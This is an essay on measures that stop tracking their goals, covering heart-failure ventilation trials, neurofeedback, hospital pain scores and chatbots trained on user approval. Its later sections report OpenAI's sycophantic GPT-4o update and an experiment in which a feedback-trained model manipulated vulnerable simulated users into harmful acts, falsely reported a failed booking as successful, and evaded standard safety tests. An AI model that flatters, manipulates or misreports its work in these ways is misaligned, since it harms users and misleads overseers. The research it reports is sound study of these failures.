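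SERVE-HF tested an adaptive breathing machine in people with heart failure. The machine greatly improved patients' breathing during sleep, but more of the patients assigned to it died than in the control group.

### A breathing rhythm that overcorrects

The imaginary machine treated obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the throat closes. In *central sleep apnoea* the throat stays open, but the brain briefly stops signalling the muscles to breathe. In people with heart failure it often takes the form of *Cheyne–Stokes respiration*, in which breaths grow deeper, then shallower, then stop, in cycles of 40 seconds or more.

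*Sleep-Disordered Breathing*, a 2026 review of the mechanisms, explains this rhythm as a control loop that overcorrects. During a pause, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and the brain responds with stronger breathing. If the response is too strong, the patient breathes out so much carbon dioxide that it falls below the level needed to trigger a breath, and breathing stops again.

*Loop gain* is the size of the response relative to the disturbance. It depends on how strongly the brain reacts to carbon dioxide, how far extra breathing lowers carbon dioxide levels, and how the circulation mixes and delays the change. In a simplified model with a loop gain of 0.5, a disturbance of 8 units causes an opposite swing of 4, then 2, then 1, and breathing settles. With a loop gain of 1.2, the swings grow from 8 to 9.6 to 11.5, until the patient stops breathing at some point in every cycle. Heart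 failure makes this worse because blood circulates slowly, so the brain reacts to carbon dioxide levels that are out of date.

Doctors measure the problem with the *apnoea-hypopnoea index*, the number of pauses and spells of shallow breathing per hour of sleep. To lower it, they can use *adaptive servo-ventilation*, in which a machine blows air through a mask and adjusts the pressure with each breath. According to *Sleep-Related Breathing Disorders*, the machine continuously measures airflow and calculates a target level of breathing. It helps more when breathing becomes shallow, withdraws help when the patient breathes too hard, and delivers breaths itself during a pause.

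ResMed, which made the machine and helped pay for the trial, gives the SERVE-HF settings in its summary, *SERVE-HF study*. By default, the pressure was 5 centimetres of water while the patient breathed out, and the machine added between 3 and 10 while the patient breathed in. Even a patient breathing steadily therefore received at least 8 on each breath in. Clinicians set up the machine in hospital while recording the patient's sleep, and raised the upper limit to control central apnoea. The machine regulated airflow, so the clinicians, not the machine, worked towards a lower index.

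### Why a lower index looked promising

Heart failure patients with central sleep apnoea tend to have worse outcomes, and the apnoea may plausibly contribute. Each pause in breathing lowers blood oxygen and may wake the patient. Low oxygen and waking both activate the sympathetic nervous system, which raises heart rate and blood pressure and makes a weak heart work harder.

An earlier trial, CANPAP, had tested a simpler machine, which delivers one continuous pressure, in 258 patients. According to *Sleep-Disordered Breathing—Do We Have to Change Gears in Heart Failure?*, the index fell by 21 events an hour with the machine and by 2 without it. The treated patients could also walk further, their hearts pumped slightly better, and their blood contained less of the stress hormone noradrenaline. Yet after about two years, they were no more likely than the patients without the machine to be alive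 without a heart transplant.

Many researchers concluded that the machine hadn't lowered the index enough, rather than that the index was a poor guide to survival, since treated patients still had 19 events an hour on average. In *Adaptive servo-ventilation for sleep-disordered breathing in patients with heart failure*, Bradley, Logan and colleagues describe a later analysis of the patients whose index fell below 15. Compared with untreated patients, these patients had a *hazard ratio* of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.97), meaning that at any given time they were dying or needing a transplant at 37% of the untreated rate.

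But the patients whose index fell below 15 were not a random group. They may already have had stronger hearts, in which case they would have lived longer with or without the machine. The analysis gave researchers a good reason to test a more effective machine, but it couldn't show that lowering the index would save lives.

### More deaths with a better index

The SERVE-HF trial included 1,325 people whose main heart chamber pumped out 45% or less of its blood with each beat. This share, the *ejection fraction*, is usually above 50% in healthy people and averaged 33% in the trial. All the patients had an index of at least 15, mostly from central events. The researchers randomly assigned 666 patients to the machine plus usual treatment and 659 to usual treatment alone, and followed them for a median of 31 months.

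The machine lowered the index as intended, from an average of 31.2 events an hour at the start to 6.6 after a year, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

*Adaptive Servo-Ventilation for Central Sleep Apnea in Systolic Heart Failure* (2015) reports a hazard ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.55) for death from any cause and 1.34 (1.09 to 1.65) for cardiovascular death. The American College of Cardiology's *Treatment of Sleep-Disordered Breathing With Predominant Central Sleep Apnea by Adaptive Servo-Ventilation* (2015) gives the absolute rates. In the machine group 34.8% of patients died, compared with 29.3% of the control group, or about one extra death for every 18 people assigned to the machine. Cardiovascular deaths accounted for the whole excess, at 29.9% against 24.0%.

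The American College of Cardiology's *SERVE-HF* (2015) reports that the trial detected no benefit to patients' quality of life, symptoms or six-minute walking distance.

The trial's main measure alone would not have revealed the harm. It counted each patient's first event, whether death, a life-saving heart procedure or an unplanned admission for worsening heart failure. Such an event occurred in 54.1% of patients with the machine and 50.8% without, a difference that could easily be chance. *Mechanisms underlying increased mortality risk in patients with heart failure* separates the components and reports that, with the machine, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular death without an earlier admission for heart failure was 2.59 (1.54 to 4.37). Among patients with an ejection fraction of 30% or less, it was 5.21 (2.11 to 12.89). These deaths were presumably sudden, so hospital admissions would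 have given little warning.

Other measurements showed no sign of harm either. In a substudy of 312 patients, ResMed reports, the machine had no apparent effect on the heart's pumping or on chemical signs of heart failure in the blood. *Effects of Adaptive Servo-Ventilation on Nocturnal Ventricular Arrhythmia in Heart Failure Patients* used recordings from the same substudy to look for dangerous heart rhythms at night. Extra heartbeats and short runs of rapid ones were no more frequent with the machine than the patients' starting levels would predict. But three nights of recording per patient could easily miss whatever precedes a sudden death. Even counting deaths would probably not have revealed the harm, because a trial of 312 patients would have had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference between death rates of 34.8% and 29.3%.

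### What might have caused the deaths

The American College of Cardiology's *Treatment of Central Sleep Apnea in Heart Failure* (2015) summarises the two mechanisms the SERVE-HF investigators proposed. The first is that the air pressure itself burdened the heart. Higher pressure in the chest can reduce how much blood a weak heart pumps, and the nervous system's response to this might disturb the heart's rhythm.

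A related idea is that the machine delivered too much air. Overbreathing removes carbon dioxide and makes the blood more alkaline, which might trigger irregular heartbeats. *Patterns of adaptive servo-ventilation settings in a real-life multicenter study* calls this part of the explanation theoretical, because no published study had measured the air delivered and the patient's physiology at the same time.

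ResMed argues that high pressure is an unlikely cause, because a further analysis found no relation between a patient's risk and the pressure delivered. The company has an interest in this conclusion, and the analysis is weaker evidence than the trial because clinicians adjusted the pressure to each patient, so those on high and low pressures probably differed in other ways. CANPAP offers somewhat better evidence. It found no increase in deaths with continuous pressure, but it enrolled far fewer people and its machine didn't add a push to each breath.

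The second mechanism is that Cheyne–Stokes respiration was protecting the patients. The pauses might rest tired breathing muscles, while the deep breaths might help the heart pump and increase the body's oxygen stores. On this view, slightly alkaline blood protects a failing heart, whereas the overbreathing explanation assumes it does harm. If the breathing pattern is protective, the index was worse than an imperfect measure for these patients, because lowering it removed something useful.

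Central apnoea could protect patients with heart failure even though those who have it die sooner. Severe heart failure might cause both the apnoea and the early deaths, in which case stopping the apnoea would not treat the underlying disease. But nobody has shown directly that the breathing pattern protects patients, and it also exposes them to low oxygen and broken sleep.

A third possibility is that the result came from how patients used the machine or how researchers analysed the trial. Among those who completed the study, 29% of the machine group stopped using the machine at some point, and 17% of the control group started some form of pressure treatment. When researchers ignored the random assignment and compared time on the machine with time off it, the extra cardiovascular risk disappeared.

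That comparison is misleading because sicker patients were more likely to refuse the machine or stop using it, so their deaths were counted in the time without it. When the researchers accounted for the original assignment, cardiovascular risk was again higher during use of the machine. The same self-selection may help explain why *Adaptive servo-ventilation and mortality in patients with systolic heart failure* (Sun, Porter and colleagues, 2023) found fewer deaths among users at a single centre. A manufacturer that relied on records from satisfied long-term users could conclude that a harmful machine was saving lives.

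Risk did not rise with the hours of use per night, which is some evidence that the machine didn't do direct damage. However, the researchers knew only the average use between visits, so they couldn't tell whether a patient had worn the mask the night they died.

The groups were also not perfectly matched at the start, when 19% of the machine group took drugs for irregular heart rhythms, compared with 14% of the control group. Even if such patients were twice as likely to die as the others, the imbalance would explain only about 1.3 percentage points of the 5.5-point difference in death rates. The trial therefore provides fairly strong evidence that the machine increased deaths, but only weak evidence of how it did so.

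### A second trial with lower pressures

ADVENT-HF, reported by Bradley and colleagues, tested a different adaptive machine, made by Philips, in 731 people with heart failure. Most had obstructive apnoea, but 198 had mainly central apnoea. By default, the machine's pressure could drop to 4 centimetres of water while the patient breathed in, half the minimum in SERVE-HF. In practice, it gave patients with central apnoea about 1.6 centimetres less support per breath. It also automatically adjusted the pressure while the patient breathed out, to keep the throat open.

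Across the whole trial, the index fell from 43 events an hour to about 3. Death rates were similar in the two groups, with 76 deaths in the 356 patients assigned to the machine and 88 in the 375 controls (hazard ratio 0.89, 0.66 to 1.21). The machine also made no clear difference to the main outcome, which combined deaths, cardiovascular admissions, new irregular rhythms of the heart's upper chambers and shocks from implanted defibrillators.

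The patients with central apnoea are the relevant comparison with SERVE-HF.

| | SERVE-HF | ADVENT-HF, central apnoea only |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,325 | 198 |
| Default minimum pressure while breathing in | 8 cm of water | 4 cm of water |
| Index at the start, machine group | 31.2 | 50.5 |
| Index on treatment | 6.6 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Deaths with the machine | 34.8% | 27.2% |
| Deaths without it | 29.3% | 34.0% |
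| Hazard ratio for death | 1.28 (1.06 to 1.55) | 0.74 (0.44 to 1.23) |

Patients given the machine also slept better in ADVENT-HF. Recordings after a month showed fewer awakenings and more deep and dreaming sleep. Over the whole trial, the machine group scored 2.8 points better on a 105-point questionnaire about living with heart failure, and 4.6 points better among those with central apnoea. They were also slightly less sleepy during the day. Patients knew whether they had the machine, which may have improved the machine group's answers but is less likely to explain the sleep recordings.

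ADVENT-HF has serious limits. After the SERVE-HF result, authorities in Germany and France stopped the recruitment of patients with central apnoea, and referrals fell elsewhere. The researchers had planned to enrol 430 such patients but recruited only 198. Then Philips recalled its machines because foam inside them could disintegrate, and the researchers had to stop the trial early. Nearly a quarter of patients assigned to the machine never started using it or gave it up. With so few central-apnoea patients, the results are compatible with anything from the machine more than halving the death rate to raising it by a fifth.

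### Does the route to a lower index matter?

If both sets of results are right, two machines produced a low index in different ways, and only one of them increased deaths. A doctor could then learn very little from the index about whether a particular machine was safe. This would fit the argument by John and colleagues that a proxy can fail to track its goal when there is more than one way of producing it.

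The difference between the trials could still be due to chance, since a rough comparison of their hazard ratios gives p ≈ 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trials also differed in more than their machines. ADVENT-HF patients were younger and had milder symptoms, used a nasal mask at first, and had their pressures set by a central laboratory. Bradley and colleagues favour the machine as the explanation, partly because they found no sign that patients with weaker hearts or worse symptoms fared worse on the one they tested. But they acknowledge that their trial can't establish this. Philips supplied the trial's machines and part of its funding. *The Intersection of Cardiology and Sleep Medicine*, a 2026 review, also treats the older machine's design as a possible partial cause.

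ADVENT-HF weakens the idea that suppressing central apnoea is harmful in itself, because its machine suppressed the apnoea at least as thoroughly. If every pause in breathing protected the heart, deaths should have risen in that trial too, though perhaps by too few to detect among 198 people.

SERVE-HF is a case of a failed surrogate endpoint, since the treatment improved a physiological measure but worsened survival. A drug given at a fixed dose can fail in the same way, with no adaptive system involved. Statisticians have formal tests for deciding whether a surrogate is reliable.

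It is also reasonable to call this Goodhart's law. Under ordinary care, patients with a low index tended to live longer, but the pattern failed once doctors used a machine to force the index down. Something similar happened to the Bank of England's measure of money. The failure is causal if the pressure changed what a low index meant. It also loosely fits the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, because the proxy tracked the goal under the existing policy and patients did worse under the new one.

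SERVE-HF doesn't show that optimising harder caused more harm. The machine followed a fixed rule rather than searching for ever lower values of the index, as a learning program might, and its default pressure may have been harmful even in patients whose index hardly needed to fall. Neither trial tested these possibilities separately by putting patients on the same machine and randomly assigning them a strict or a relaxed target for the index. If deaths rose as the target became stricter, the pursuit of the index would be the cause, whereas equally high deaths under both targets would more likely be due to the default pressure.

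### When the patient learns to produce the signal

A ventilator acts on a patient who is asleep, whereas in *neurofeedback* the patient is the one who adapts. A sensor measures brain activity, a program checks whether that activity is on target, and the patient sees or hears a reward when it is. Over many sessions the patient learns to earn the reward more often. Biofeedback works the same way with other signals, such as heart rhythm or breathing.

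In this arrangement, the wearer's brain can act as an optimiser even when the program's rules are fixed, because it searches for ways to satisfy them. Bose (2026) argues in *Why Meditation Wearables Fail* that this makes current meditation devices fail in three ways.

The first is *proxy mismatch*, where the signal doesn't correspond to the intended benefit. The Muse headband plays soothing sounds when it detects calm brain activity, but people who are drowsy or detached can produce similar activity. The Unyte IOM2 advances a game when the user breathes slowly. Bose, who has used it, points out that someone could do well at the game while planning a shopping list.

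The second is *strategy shortcutting*, in which the user finds an easier way to produce the signal, perhaps without realising it. Small jaw movements create electrical interference that can look like a change in brain activity, so a user might learn a facial expression instead of a mental skill. More worryingly, a person who suppresses emotions can produce the same sensor readings as a calm one. Bose fears that a device would reward this as readily as real composure.

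The third is *transfer failure*, in which a user learns a real skill but can use it only with the device on. An app that tracks scores during sessions would record steady progress even though the user was no calmer at work.

Bose writes that the behaviour with the highest expected score, arg max E[*R*], is not close to the behaviour with the greatest expected benefit, arg max E[*V*]. Even so, a user who pursues the score can end up better off than before. Breathing six times a minute, for example, may earn a perfect score and reduce stress without teaching anyone to meditate. Bose acknowledges moderate benefits of this kind from heart-rhythm biofeedback, with mixed evidence on whether they last outside sessions.

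### Four criteria for a better device

Bose proposes four design criteria:

1. The device should target one thing that it can measure and that comes before the intended benefit in the chain of causes. For meditation, Bose chooses the moment the mind starts to wander.
2. It should give a neutral cue when the mind wanders and never reward a good state, so no scores, badges or pleasant sounds.
3. It should detect wandering only from fast brain signals, in windows of half a second. Heart rate and breathing change over several seconds, so a cue based on them would come too late.
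4. It should count as successful only if the user improves without it.

The fourth includes a test in which the device records for two weeks without giving cues. For the next six weeks it gives cues in all but one session a week, and for the last two weeks users meditate without it. The device has worked if users then notice that their minds have wandered more quickly than they did at the start. If they improve only while wearing it, they have become dependent on it.

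This last criterion is the most useful, because it replaces the device's own score with a held-out measure. But ten weeks of meditation might improve anyone's attention, so the test needs a comparison group, and Bose recommends sham controls elsewhere in the paper. The final phase also relies entirely on what users report when an app prompts them, whereas earlier phases can use brain recordings as well. Unless researchers measure the first and last phases the same way, a change of method could look like progress.

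The second criterion solves less than Bose suggests. If a cue means that the user has drifted off, silence becomes the reward, and a user could still learn a shortcut, such as clenching the jaw to keep the device quiet.

For devices that stimulate the brain as well as record it, Bose would go further and have a person set the stimulation strength by hand at the start of each session. The software then couldn't adjust the current to get a better score from its own classifier. This would prevent one kind of runaway loop, but it would also rule out adaptive devices like the Parkinson's stimulators, which seem to help many patients.

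Bose's paper presents no new data. It describes plausible ways users could go wrong, but doesn't measure how many clench their jaws, suppress their feelings or become dependent. Its claim that every current device shares the flaw therefore rests on how the devices work, and trials are needed to show whether users are failing to benefit.

### Trials with sham feedback

The best evidence on neurofeedback comes from trials in which some participants receive *sham* feedback that doesn't depend on the brain signal being trained. Both groups wear the sensors, attend the sessions and hope to improve, so a difference between them should reflect the feedback itself.

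In 2021 the Neurofeedback Collaborative Group published a large trial of this kind in 144 children aged 7 to 10 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). All had a high ratio of slow theta waves to faster beta waves in their brain recordings, and the treatment rewarded them for lowering that ratio over 38 sessions. For the control group, the program used earlier recordings and added interference from the child's own movements, so that the display still reacted to fidgeting. Neither the families nor the staff who ran the sessions knew which version a child was getting.

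Parents and teachers rated the children's inattention. Both the neurofeedback and control groups improved a great deal, and at the end of treatment they differed by only 0.01 standard deviations. Clinicians judged 61% of the neurofeedback group and 54% of the control group to be much improved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At a follow-up 13 months later, the groups still did not differ significantly in inattention, although the children who had received real feedback were taking less medication.

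Without a control group, a clinic would have seen large improvements and credited the brain training. The children may have benefited from the attention and routine, or from practice at sitting still, which the sham feedback also encouraged. They may have improved as they grew older, or their parents may have expected to see a change. Bose recognises the same difficulty in older research. A meta-analysis by Arns and colleagues found that children with ADHD improved after neurofeedback, but it couldn't show that the targeted brain changes were the reason.

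A meta-analysis by Westwood and colleagues later combined 38 randomised trials of neurofeedback for ADHD. When the people rating symptoms probably didn't know who had received neurofeedback, the average benefit was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.18). In trials that used established training protocols, the average benefit was 0.21 (0.02 to 0.40), which is small but may be real.

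For meditation, Bose relies on a 2024 review by Treves and colleagues. It found that people could fairly consistently change the targeted signal during a session, but the evidence for better mental health or effects outside the session was inconsistent, and many of the studies lacked a good sham control. One would expect this pattern if Bose's three failures were common, but also if the training were too short or the signal had little to do with mental health.

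The trial in children allows the same range of explanations. The children may never have learned to lower the ratio, they may have learned to but with no effect on their attention, or some may have found a shortcut. Only the last is strategy shortcutting, and a comparison of average symptoms can't distinguish it from the other two. Bose also goes too far in claiming that no evaluation framework for clinical neurofeedback makes unassisted function the primary outcome, since parents and teachers in this trial rated how the children behaved at home and at school, without sensors on their heads.

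## Hospitals and chatbots judged by satisfaction

In the neurofeedback trial, researchers used ratings from parents and teachers to track how the children were doing, but nobody's pay depended on the ratings and no program learned from them. Ratings have affected American hospitals and ChatGPT more directly. From 2012, part of a hospital's income depended on how patients rated their care, including pain control. In 2025 OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT partly on its users' approval and withdrew it within days.

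### How pain scores came to affect hospital payments

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people. *Measuring Patient Experience and Patient Satisfaction*, a comparison of European and American surveys, reports that CMS helped to develop HCAHPS, a national survey of hospital patients, in 2002. Hospitals began using it voluntarily in 2006. Since 2012 its results have counted towards a programme that pays hospitals more for better care.

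The sums were small. At one stage, the survey made up 30% of a hospital's score, and the score affected 2% of its Medicare payments. The whole survey therefore affected about 60 cents of every $100 in Medicare payments, and pain was only one of its ten topics.

According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, the survey asked how often patients' pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. Many doctors feared that these questions rewarded them for prescribing opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction. In *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic*, a hospital doctor described the attitude as "Pain should be controlled, doesn't matter what dose of pain medication we use", and believed that a hospital "does not get paid" if its patients' pain is poorly controlled. The real penalty is much smaller, so doctors may have felt much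 more pressure than the payment formula justified.

In April 2016 the American Hospital Association urged the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services to temporarily remove the pain questions from its hospital payment formula. The association still wanted hospitals to ask about pain and publish the results, and it hoped that better questions would eventually count towards payment again. Until then, the answers would have served as a measure without being a financial target.

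The government proposed the change that July. According to its statement, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, many clinicians felt pressure to overprescribe even though the questions had "a very limited connection" to Medicare payments. In November, CMS (2016) confirmed that it would remove pain from the formula, but noted "no empirical evidence of such an effect" on prescribing.

CMS also replaced the questions with new ones about how often staff had talked to patients about their pain and its treatment. Critics thought even these might encourage prescribing, and CMS (2018) announced that it would drop them too, partly to comply with a new law on opioids. The change applied to patients discharged from October 2019. It removed any remaining pressure to prescribe, but CMS could no longer use the survey to identify hospitals that neglected their patients' pain.

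### Did the questions increase opioid prescribing?

The questions could have caused overprescribing in the way critics feared only if doctors responded to the incentive by prescribing more opioids. Doctors would have had a financial reason to continue only if the extra opioids also raised the scores. Most of the research examines whether they did, and it suggests that they had little effect.

The best-known study, by Lee and colleagues in 2017, used insurance claims from 31,481 patients who had surgery at 47 Michigan hospitals. According to HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores*, the researchers added up the opioids patients obtained in the 30 days after discharge, compared the amounts with the hospitals' pain scores, and found no association. Most patients said their pain was well managed however much their hospital prescribed, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

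The survey covered pain during the hospital stay, but the researchers counted drugs that patients obtained afterwards. A doctor who gave more morphine on the ward might have raised the survey scores without affecting the drug count.

Later, 43 Michigan hospitals adopted guidelines that reduced the average prescription after nine common operations from 26 pills to 18. OR Manager reports that patients' ratings of pain and satisfaction stayed the same. Patients took only about half the pills they received, which may explain why smaller prescriptions didn't change their ratings. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have hidden a small effect. Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, also found no change in satisfaction after one institution cut its prescribing, but only 25 of their 113 patients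 had surgery after the cut. A study of that size would probably miss a change smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations.

These results make it unlikely that hospitals could raise their scores much by prescribing more opioids after surgery. The questions may still have done harm, because a doctor who wrongly believed that opioids raised scores might have prescribed more. Testing this would require comparing hospitals whose pay depended on the pain questions with similar hospitals whose pay did not, and none of these studies did so.

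Venkatesh, Raza and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI*, give the pain scores as an example of Goodhart's law, but the study they cite for it, by Lee and colleagues, found no association. The case is good evidence that officials and doctors feared a Goodhart failure, but weak evidence that one occurred.

### Satisfied patients and higher death rates

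Satisfaction may be a poor guide to good care in general. Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, used a national survey that followed 51,946 American adults for two years. Participants said how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the answers into one score and used it to divide the participants into four groups. They also checked death records for 36,428 of the participants over an average of 3.9 years.

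After adjustment for age, income, health and earlier use of care, the most satisfied quarter of patients were 26% more likely to die than the least satisfied (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53). About 3.8% of the whole sample died, so an increase of this size would mean roughly one extra death per 100 people. The most satisfied also spent 9% more on prescription drugs and had 12% higher odds of hospital admission the following year, though they were slightly less likely to visit an emergency department.

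Fenton and colleagues suggest that some doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that do little good and occasionally do harm. Another explanation is that sicker patients may rely more on their doctors, appreciate them more and also die sooner. The researchers tried to account for this by excluding people with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, and the hazard ratio for death rose to 1.44.

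They returned to the question in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), with a larger sample of 92,952 people, 907 of whom died within the two years of the survey. The table compares each group's risk of death with that of the least satisfied group.

| Satisfaction | 2012 study, fully adjusted | 2019 study, adjusted for social factors only | 2019 study, also adjusted for health |
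|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second quarter | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Third quarter | 1.02 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| Highest quarter | 1.26 | 0.91 | 1.57 |

Satisfied patients were no more likely to die until the researchers compared people who reported similar health. Even then, the extra risk was significant only in women, which the researchers had not predicted. Jerant and colleagues argue that because the link appeared only after adjusting for health, it is unlikely that satisfied patients died more because they were sicker. If illness were the cause, the adjustment should have weakened the link.

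The adjustment relied heavily on people's ratings of their own health, which could have created the link between satisfaction and death. Suppose two women both rate their health 7 out of 10. One rates everything generously, including her doctor, and a stricter judge would rate her health 5. The other is strict, and her health really is a 7. The adjustment would treat them as equally healthy, yet the more satisfied woman would be more likely to die, even if both had identical care. Adding the number of chronic diseases, prescriptions and hospital visits didn't weaken the link, which makes this explanation less likely, but those counts are only a rough guide to how ill somebody is.

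In *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, Xu and colleagues reanalysed the data behind the 2012 mortality result. They found a significant link between satisfaction and deaths that medical care could not have prevented, but no significant link for preventable deaths. If poor care were killing satisfied patients, one might expect the opposite. The lack of a link could also reflect too little data, since UCLA slides on the reanalysis give hazard ratios of 1.27 and 1.28 for preventable deaths in the middle two satisfaction groups, neither significant. More than half the participants had moved to a different satisfaction group a year later, so a single rating is weak evidence of someone's care over several years.

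The proposed mechanism has mixed support. Jerant and colleagues cite their earlier finding that patients were less satisfied when doctors refused their requests. But *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* reports that groups of patients who received more low-value care didn't rate their care more highly. Both findings could be true, because doctors order many useless tests that patients didn't request. Some evidence also supports using satisfaction as a guide, since hospitals with more satisfied patients have had slightly fewer readmissions within 30 days for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

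More data of this kind can't settle whether pleasing patients kills some of them, because patients who are easy to please may differ in ways that no survey records. These studies also didn't measure how hard each doctor was trying to raise satisfaction. Even if satisfied patients die sooner because of their care, the studies wouldn't show whether payment incentives made the problem worse. A trial could tie pay to satisfaction at randomly chosen clinics, then compare treatments and deaths with those at other clinics.

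### How users' approval trains a chatbot

A chatbot's training can respond to approval much more directly than a doctor does. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers start with a model trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

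The weight given to each signal matters as much as the signals themselves. Suppose a user describes a reckless business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The quality signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the user approval signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If quality has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the same two signals are weighted equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

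### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April OpenAI had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The company began restoring the previous version the next day.

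OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also says that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can worsen sycophancy in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

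OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change might help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret, but it wouldn't help if the chatbot had changed what satisfied them.

Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response. Measuring whether users like a model is a poor way to check one trained to be liked. The testers' unease was the closest thing OpenAI had to a held-out measure of whether the answers were good for people.

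OpenAI's system, used by hundreds of millions of people, clearly got worse after a change in how it was optimised. It is less clear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, and the account comes from the company responsible. The account also doesn't measure how many users were harmed.

### An experiment with easily influenced users

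In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of user approval in a controlled experiment. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model to write more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.

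In the therapy conversations, a simulated user described a problem, such as being tempted to take drugs again. In the first version of the experiment, every user rewarded answers that supported the harmful desire, and within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use, theft and violence.

That version is unrealistic, because many people who ask for help would object to such advice. The researchers therefore made most users reward good advice and only a minority reward encouragement. The users' descriptions made the minority seem gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others independent. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the rest appropriate advice.

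Training can favour exploiting a vulnerable minority even when the extra reward is small. Suppose users give +1 to an answer they like and −1 to any other, and a vulnerable 2% prefer encouragement to good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice earns an average of 0.96, while one that encourages everyone earns −0.96. A model that gives each group the answer it likes earns 1, only 0.04 more than good advice for everyone.

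The harm is also easy to miss in averages. If 2% of users are vulnerable, about 980 in a random sample of 1,000 would receive good advice. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the model trained with this mix of users, and it scored about the same as before training.

In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped most of the lying, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

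Mixing in standard safety training didn't solve the problem either. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model had become safer.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone. But the result suggests that developers can't rely on a model's explanations to reveal the problem.

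The experiment provides strong evidence that training on approval can produce targeted harm, because the researchers controlled the training and measured the model before and after it. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed similar behaviour. The experiment can't show how often this would happen with people, since the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. Williams and colleagues say that a trial with real users would be costly and might be unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on ratings led models to mislead human judges about whether answers were correct.

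### Ratings of support chatbots and later well-being

Some people do benefit from a chatbot they rate highly. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group, compared with 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The difference remained at eight weeks.

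Comparison with a waiting list may exaggerate the benefit, because people on the list know they are getting nothing. The symptom scores are also self-reports. Therabot was trained on conversations that experts wrote for the purpose, rather than on its users' approval. The trial therefore shows that high ratings and better health can occur together, but not that they still would if a program were trained on the ratings.

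*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 1,604 people considered disputes with others, in some cases from their own lives, and received either flattering or more critical chatbot answers. Those who received flattery became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. The experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anybody's relationships suffered.

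In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks. At the end, those who had used the chatbot most were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less. A company that treated heavy use as a sign of satisfaction would have counted these people as successes. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Fenton and colleagues' study of satisfied patients has the same limitation.

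None of these three studies compared a chatbot trained on its users' ratings with one trained without them, which would be the most direct test of whether optimising for users' approval harms their well-being.

### Incentives for people and training for programs

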